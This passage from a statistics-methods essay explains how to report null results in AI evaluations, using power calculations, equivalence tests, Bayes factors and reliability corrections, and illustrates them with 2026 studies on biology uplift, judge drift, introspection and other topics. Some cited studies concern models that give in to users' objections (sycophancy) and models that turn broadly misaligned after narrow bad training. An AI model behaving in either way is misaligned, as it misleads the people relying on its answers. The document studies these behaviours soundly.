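Low counts cause similar problems in studies of what people can do with a model's help. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory skills that someone could misuse. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, to use either leading language models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Participants worked without human guidance in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The staff who assessed their work did not know each participant's group.

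The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people with language models (5.2%) and five with the internet alone (6.6%) did so. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or raising it 2.6 times. With two more successes, the language-model group would have had the higher rate. It would have needed at least 13 successes in total for a statistically significant advantage over the other group's five.

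Based on pilot simulations, Hong and colleagues had expected much higher success rates, 18.8% in the internet group and 40.4% in the language-model group. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have given 90% power. With the rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% to detect a tripling.

For 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is

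n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are now the success rates in the two groups. As a worked example, detecting a doubling from 6.6% to 13.2% would take about 317 people per group. The trial used a one-sided test, which needs only about 250, but that is still more than three times as many as it had.

### What finer outcomes add

An all-or-nothing outcome counts someone who failed at the last step the same as someone who never started. It also can't be more common than its rarest part. The table shows how the groups did on each task, and the last column compares how many people reached an intermediate milestone that the researchers had defined in advance. (The percentages for the last three tasks follow from the differences and ratios that Hong and colleagues report.)

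| Outcome | Internet only | With language models | Ratio (95% interval) | Ratio for the milestone (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | None defined |
| Cell culture (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.17 (0.95 to 1.46) |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 1.21 (0.71 to 2.06) |
| Virus production (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.99 (0.44 to 2.19) |
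| RNA measurement | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.97 (0.87 to 4.55) |

The intervals are narrowest for cell culture, where about half of the participants succeeded. If language models raised the success rate by a quarter, a trial of this size would have about a 55% chance of detecting the increase if the starting rate were 55%, but only about a 10% chance if it were 6.6%. People with language models completed cell culture about six days sooner on average (p = .02), but this was one of several outcomes the researchers tested without correcting for multiple comparisons.

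After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues fitted a Bayesian model to the data from all five tasks (the four in the table and a preliminary pipetting test). It accounts for differences in people's skill and in the tasks' difficulty, and uses data from the other tasks to inform the estimate for each one. The Bayesian model estimates that language models multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. For the three core tasks together, the estimate is 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35).

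The pooled estimate makes a large benefit per task unlikely but is consistent with a moderate benefit or none. It also depends on treating five quite different tasks as examples of one kind. The upper limit of 2.62 applies to a single task, and a project that requires several in a row could benefit more. For example, if models doubled the chance of success at each of two independent stages, they would quadruple the chance of completing both.

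The researchers also divided the four tasks in the table into 22 steps. At 21 of them, a larger share of the language-model group than of the other group reached the step. These 21 results are not independent, because the steps within a task follow one another and a group that starts ahead tends to stay ahead. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so an advantage in one task could carry over to another. A statistical model of how far each person got, fitted separately for each task, gave a probability of 81% to 96% that language models helped, depending on the task. These results suggest a benefit that the main outcome couldn't show.

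Finer outcomes are useful only if they measure progress towards the outcome of concern. Some of the 22 steps record only that a participant started a task or requested materials. The language-model group did worse at only one step, completing molecular cloning, so models may help people begin that task without helping them finish it. The analysis of steps would hide such a difference because it assumes that language models improve the odds by the same factor at every step of a task. The milestone for virus production also doesn't work as an easier version of the final outcome. It used a different measurement, and fewer people with language models reached the milestone (13.0%) than completed the task (18.2%).

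A low success rate doesn't always prevent a study from finding an effect. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices without language models answered about 5% of questions correctly on computer-based biology tests, while those with models answered over 17% correctly. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with models, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. Such a study pools answers from several benchmarks, so it has far more successes to count than a study that records one all-or-nothing result per person. Both this study and the laboratory trial can be right, because answering questions on a computer doesn't require the practical skills that the trial tested. The trial also used models from mid-2025, so even a precise estimate from it would not show how much newer models help.

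## What to report with a null result

Hong and colleagues reported the statistical power of their biology trial alongside its null result, so readers can see how likely it was to miss a real benefit. Four other studies from 2026 also state what their null findings can rule out, though some claim more than others.

### The smallest effect a design can detect

Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, studied how scores change when researchers replace a judge model with a newer version. Old and new versions of Qwen, Gemma and Mistral often scored the same research proposals differently. To test whether differences in knowledge explained this, Zhang and Yang gave both versions of Qwen and Gemma identical lists of facts about each proposal. This narrowed the gap between versions by .060 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from −.039 to .158. This reduction is not statistically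 significant, and the interval implies a standard error of about .050.

An estimate is significant at the usual 5% level if it lies at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true effect is exactly that large, half of all estimates will fall short of the threshold. For 80% power, the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, because 80% of estimates land above the point 0.84 standard errors below the true value. This gives

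minimum detectable effect = (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

For the lists of facts, this is about .14 standard deviations. The gap between versions was about .3 in both families, so the study had a good chance of detecting an effect if the facts had closed half the gap.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looks for the internal structure that makes a model broadly harmful after training on narrow bad advice. Nadaf tabulates the minimum detectable effect of each design and counts a non-significant result as evidence of absence only for effects above that size. For smaller effects, the result shows only that the design could not have detected them.

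The calculation depends on what counts as one observation. In one test, Nadaf asked whether an edit to the model's weights acts selectively on broad misalignment. With 195 probes, the minimum detectable effect was .335 standard deviations and the 95% interval ran from −.334 to .139. The interval lies within ±.40, the range Nadaf had set in advance as too small to matter. But the 195 probes come from only 75 distinct prompts, and answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If additional probes of the same prompt added no information, the standard error would grow by a factor of √(195 ÷ 75), or about 1.6. The minimum detectable effect would then be about .54, and the interval would run from −.48 to .28, which extends below −.40. Nadaf acknowledges the problem and, at the level of prompts, claims only that the test found no significant effect.

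### Testing whether an effect is too small to matter

A non-significant result fails to show that an effect differs from zero. To show that it is negligible, researchers have to name a margin and test against that instead. The standard equivalence test, known as two one-sided tests or TOST, works as follows:

1. Choose the smallest effect that would matter, ideally before collecting data. Call it the margin.
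2. Test whether the data rule out an effect at or above the positive margin.
3. Test whether they rule out an effect at or below the negative margin.
4. If both tests are significant at the 5% level, conclude that the effect lies between the two margins.

The reported p-value is the larger of the two. The procedure gives the same answer as checking whether the 90% interval fits inside the margins. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test uses 5% in one direction only.)

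*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal et al., 2026) uses an equivalence test in an audit of SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often a model gives in when a user objects to its answer. SycEval puts an instruction to answer concisely inside the objection, and Gupta and colleagues moved it to the original question. With this change, the share of responses that followed the user fell by 5.1 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and rose by 0.7 points on Qwen3 4B. The paper reports the Qwen3 4B result as its one confirmed null, based on 196 questions and a margin of ±4.5 points set beforehand (equivalence test, p = .0415).

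Passing the equivalence test also took some luck. The p-value implies a standard error of about 2.2 points, so the 90% interval runs from about −2.9 to 4.3, only just inside the margin. An estimate more than 0.9 points from zero would have failed. Even if the position of the instruction had no effect at all, a study of this size would pass only about a third of the time. Researchers who hope to report a confirmed null therefore need a power calculation for the equivalence test as well as for the ordinary one.

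A second result in the same paper went the other way. On multiple-choice questions, a compressed version of Qwen3 4B gave in 7.8 points less often when a similar instruction came with the question (p = .10). With only 36 questions, the data could rule out only differences larger than 15.2 points in either direction, and Gupta and colleagues label the result unresolved. When they reran the model at full precision, the difference was 11.1 points in the same direction and just significant (p = .0455), which would have contradicted a report of "no effect" from the first run.

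An effect can also be clearly different from zero and still too small to matter. Nadaf found that misaligned answers were more probable from a model trained on bad data from four subjects together than from a model made by adding up the weight changes of four models trained on one subject each. The difference was 12.6 nats (units of log-probability), with an interval from 9.3 to 16.0. Nadaf had decided beforehand that only a difference of 47.3 nats or more would be substantial. The interval is well within ±47.3, but Nadaf does not claim equivalence, because the study trained each single-subject model only once and more test prompts can't reveal variation between training runs.

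### Margins that come from the data

Researchers who have not chosen a margin can turn the test around and look for the tightest margin that their data support:

tightest margin = size of the estimate + 1.645 × standard error

For the lists of facts, this is .060 + 1.645 × .050, or about .143 standard deviations. Zhang and Yang call such values exclusion bounds. The data rule out effects at least that large, but nobody decided beforehand that smaller ones would be unimportant. This matters because even a poor study can rule out effects beyond some margin. The test is "significant" whether the bound is ±.143, which might satisfy most readers, or ±.8, which would rule out almost no plausible effects.

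Zhang and Yang themselves report an inconclusive result as a null in parts of their paper. In an exploratory analysis of 55 proposals, the gap between the two judge versions narrowed by .214 standard deviations more when both were given a list of the proposal's known defects than when both were given a list from another proposal. Zhang and Yang then tried to replicate this with the Mistral judges on 33 proposals and got −.082, with an interval from −.493 to .329. In the appendix, they write that the exclusion bound of ±.427 is too wide and that readers should treat the result as inconclusive. Elsewhere, they call it a null and say the original effect failed to replicate. "Inconclusive" is the better description, because the original estimate of .214 lies well inside the new interval, and a replication with this standard error (about .21) had only about a 27% chance of detecting an effect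 of that size, even with the one-sided test they used.

*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports a far tighter bound. Ferrara altered the internal activations of eight open-weight models while they worked, then asked them whether anything had changed. The measure was AUROC, the probability that a model's answer points to a change more strongly after a real alteration than after a sham one, with ties counted as half. Chance is .50, and the result over 11,216 paired trials was about .5007. The tightest margin around .50 was 0.15 percentage points.

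Ferrara also showed that the method could have found an effect. A model Ferrara trained to report such alterations got all 100 altered and all 100 sham trials right. A simple classifier that read the activations directly detected alterations with accuracies of 95.8% and 75.0% in two models, where guessing would give 50%. A positive control of this kind shows whether the test responds at all when the ability is present, which no interval can show.

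The bound covers only two of the eight models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, which supplied all 11,216 trials. Qwen gave the same yes-or-no answer in every trial that could be scored, and a constant answer has an AUROC of exactly .50 with no sampling error. If the scores are yes-or-no answers, a margin of 0.15 points is possible only if the answer differed between the real and sham runs in about 1% of pairs or fewer. So the bound is tight mostly because the answers almost never change, which is the pattern a floor or ceiling effect produces. Qwen's stated confidence did change, and it distinguished real from sham alterations with an AUROC of .647. Ferrara therefore limits the null result to the models' yes-or-no reports.

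### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how well two hypotheses predicted the data. The version that measures support for a null is

BF₀₁ = probability of the data if there is no effect ÷ probability of the data if there is an effect

Gupta and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 11.89 for the confirmed null in Qwen3 4B, so the data are about 12 times as probable if the position of the instruction makes no difference. They also tested whether adding an explicit "I think the answer is X" matters when the user's objection already names that answer. For one type of objection, the Bayes factor was 2.64, which they call inconclusive. For another it was 3.95, which they count as favouring the null. By a common convention, values above 3 are moderate evidence. But the estimate for the second type was 4.3 points, with an equivalence bound of ±9.0, so a sizeable effect remained possible.

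The hypothesis that "there is an effect" makes no predictions until someone specifies which effects are plausible, and that choice can matter a great deal. Suppose the plausible effects follow a normal distribution around zero with standard deviation T, and the estimate has standard error SE and lies z standard errors from zero. Then

BF₀₁ = √(1 + T²/SE²) × e^(−(z²/2) × T²/(T² + SE²))

The confirmed null has an estimate of 0.7 points and a standard error of 2.2. If T, the standard deviation of the effect under the alternative hypothesis, is 20 points, the Bayes factor in favor of the null is about 9. If T is 5 points, it is about 2.4, and the same data are inconclusive. A larger T favors the null here because it gives more probability to large effects, which fit a small estimate poorly. Researchers who report a Bayes factor should therefore state the assumed distribution, and preferably show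 the result for a narrower one.

A Bayes factor helps distinguish evidence for no effect from a lack of evidence. When the practical question is whether an effect is small enough to ignore, an equivalence test addresses it more directly, because the margin is in the units of the measurement and readers can disagree with the margin chosen.

### What existing guidance covers

In *Psychological Science Needs a Standard Practice of Reporting the Reliability of Cognitive-Behavioral Measurements*, Parsons, Kruijt and Fox (2019) ask psychologists to routinely report reliability for experimental tasks, as they already tend to do for questionnaires. If a paper reports the reliability of both measures, a reader can work out how much noise would shrink the correlation between them. But the reader can't work out from reliability alone how many models would have been enough, or how large a correlation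 would have mattered.

STREAM (2025) is a standard for how AI developers describe dangerous-capability evaluations in their model reports. Among other things, it calls for confidence intervals and the number of runs, which help readers judge how precise a single model's score is. A study that correlates scores across models also needs to report their reliability, since precise scores can still have low reliability if the models hardly differ.

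AI 800-3 (February 2026), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, covers statistical models that split the variance of evaluation results into its sources. This breakdown is the best basis for deciding whether to add items or runs. But a breakdown for the harm test alone leaves out error in the trait measure, which affects the correlation between the two. It also can't establish how large an effect must be to matter.

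A reader of a null finding needs all of this in one place, together with a margin and a verdict.

### A reporting list

The list below is short enough to fit in a table or a paragraph beside the result. The right-hand column gives a worked example in which researchers correlate a questionnaire about risk-taking with a test of harmful behaviour.

| What to report | Worked example |
|---|---|
| Model pool | 60 models from 15 developers, with versions and dates |
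| Mean and spread of both scores | Questionnaire 2.9, SD 0.4 (scale from 1 to 5); harmful responses 8%, SD 4 points |
| Share of models at the floor, the ceiling or any single value | Questionnaire: no more than 3 models on any value; harm test: 2 models at 0% |
| Items, runs and judges | 20 questions and 100 scenarios, one run each, one judge |
| Reliability of both measures, with 95% intervals | Questionnaire .70 (.50 to .82); harm test .60 (.33 to .76) |
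| Sources of variance that the reliabilities cover | Choice of items and randomness of output, from split halves; not wording or judge |
| Raw estimate | r = .05 (95% interval −.21 to .30) |
| Corrected estimate | r = .08 (95% interval −.32 to .46) |
| Smallest effect of interest | A true correlation of .30, chosen before data collection |
| Verdict | Inconclusive |

Following Spearman's formula, the corrected values are the raw ones divided by √(.70 × .60), or .65. The verdict is based on an equivalence test with margins of ±.30. The raw 90% interval runs from −.17 to .26, and the corrected one from −.26 to .40. Because the corrected interval extends beyond .30, the data do not rule out a relation large enough to matter.

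Accounting for reliability changes the conclusion here. The uncorrected 90% interval fits inside ±.30, so researchers who ignored measurement error would report a confirmed null. But the ±.30 margin applies to the true correlation, while the interval is for the observed one. If the true correlation is .30, the expected observed correlation is only .19, which falls within the interval because its upper limit is .26.

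The researchers could have known before they started that this design would never confirm a null. With 60 models, the 90% interval extends about .22 on either side of a correlation near zero, but the margin is only .19 after attenuation, so the interval would have crossed at least one limit whatever correlation they observed. They would need about 74 models for any chance of confirming a null, and about 225 at these reliabilities for an 80% chance if the true correlation is zero. Raising both reliabilities to .90 would reduce the 225 to about 115, but would require roughly four times as many comparable questions and six times as many scenarios. Even with error-free scores, they would need about 92 models.

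The smallest effect of interest is the hardest entry to fill in, because it depends on what someone wants to do with the result. One way to choose it is to consider how useful a given correlation would be for a decision. If the trait and harmful behaviour correlate at .30 and both are roughly normally distributed, then of two randomly chosen models, the one with the lower trait score is also less harmful about 60% of the time. A developer deciding which models to test more thoroughly might find that useful. Someone who wants to replace the harm test with the questionnaire would need a much stronger relation and could set the margin at .70 or higher. By that standard, the same data are a clear negative result, since the corrected interval ends at .40. Publishing the interval lets readers apply the margin that suits their own use.

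The entry about single values is included because scores can cluster anywhere on a scale. The newer Mistral judge that Zhang and Yang tested gave 93% of proposals the same score, which readers could miss if a report included only the counts of the lowest and highest possible scores.

### Objections to correcting for reliability

Corrected correlations can exceed 1, as the upper limit for verbosity did in the 25-model study of self-reports, and some researchers distrust them for this reason. A value above 1 is a sign that the data barely constrain the true correlation or that an assumption has failed, and cutting it off at 1 would hide the problem.

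Reliability estimates are noisy and hold only for one pool of models, but they needn't be exact to support a verdict. Researchers can work out how reliable the two measures would have to be for the verdict to change. In the worked example, the reliability of the harm test could plausibly be anywhere from .33 to .76. For the verdict to change, the square root of the product of the two reliabilities would have to reach about .87. If both reliabilities were at the top of their intervals, it would be only .79, and the upper limit of the corrected 90% interval would be .33. If both were at the bottom, the upper limit would be .65. The study is inconclusive in every case. When the verdict does depend on which values are used, that is worth reporting too. This check requires reliabilities estimated from the study's own pool of models.

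The third objection is more serious, because classical formulas treat a judge as a source of random noise, and judges can fail in ways that are not random. The newer Mistral judge's final scores had stopped varying, even though it still wrote a specific comment on each proposal and the number of defects it listed still distinguished sound proposals from flawed ones. No correction can recover differences that are missing from the scores. When Zhang and Yang had judges score the proposals twice, the two sets of rankings correlated at .68 to .82, except for the older Mistral judge at .34. Based on these correlations, a retest would have raised suspicion about the older Mistral judge, which used more of the scale, but not about the newer one.

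The failure also depended on the scoring instructions and the material being scored. When Zhang and Yang paraphrased the instructions without changing their meaning, the share of proposals that received the most common score fell from 90% to between 50% and 73%. The same judge still distinguished good from bad on a set of code reviews. Reliability measured with other instructions or material would not have revealed the problem.

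Zhang and Yang propose checking a new judge on a small set of material of known quality, using about 200 calls. Under their rule, researchers should not use a judge that gives more than half of the material the same score, or that separates sound from flawed items by less than .30 standard deviations. Two later tests on commercial judges gave sensible results, but neither judge had collapsed, so the rule has not yet detected a new collapsed judge. Zhang and Yang also chose the thresholds after seeing much of their data. Still, the check tests whether a judge's scores separate sound items from flawed ones, which reliability alone does not show. Researchers who study harmful behaviour could do the same with responses that people have already labelled as safe or harmful.

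Finally, low reliability can become an excuse for dismissing null results. Someone who believes that a trait predicts harm can blame the measurements every time, so that no study ever counts against the belief. The reporting list limits this by having researchers state the smallest effect of interest and an acceptable reliability before they see the results, so they can't make either standard stricter afterwards. An inconclusive result also doesn't support a relation between the trait and harm. In the worked example, a true correlation of −.20 fits the data as well as one of .35 does.

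Noisy measures can also rule out a correlation of a given size. Suppose the 60 models had produced a correlation of −.10 instead of .05. The corrected 90% interval would then run from −.48 to .18, which excludes a positive correlation of .30 despite the modest reliabilities. Any observed correlation below about −.02 would have excluded it, which happens about 44% of the time if the true correlation is zero. Someone who still believed in a correlation of .30 and blamed noise for the result would have to claim that the reliabilities are much lower than estimated, and readers can judge how plausible that is from the intervals in the list.

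Positive results need the same scrutiny, since a small sample or a biased judge can also inflate a correlation. If researchers examine reliability only when a result disappoints them, the literature will accumulate positive findings that nobody has checked. Researchers can avoid this by filling in the list for every correlation before they know the result.
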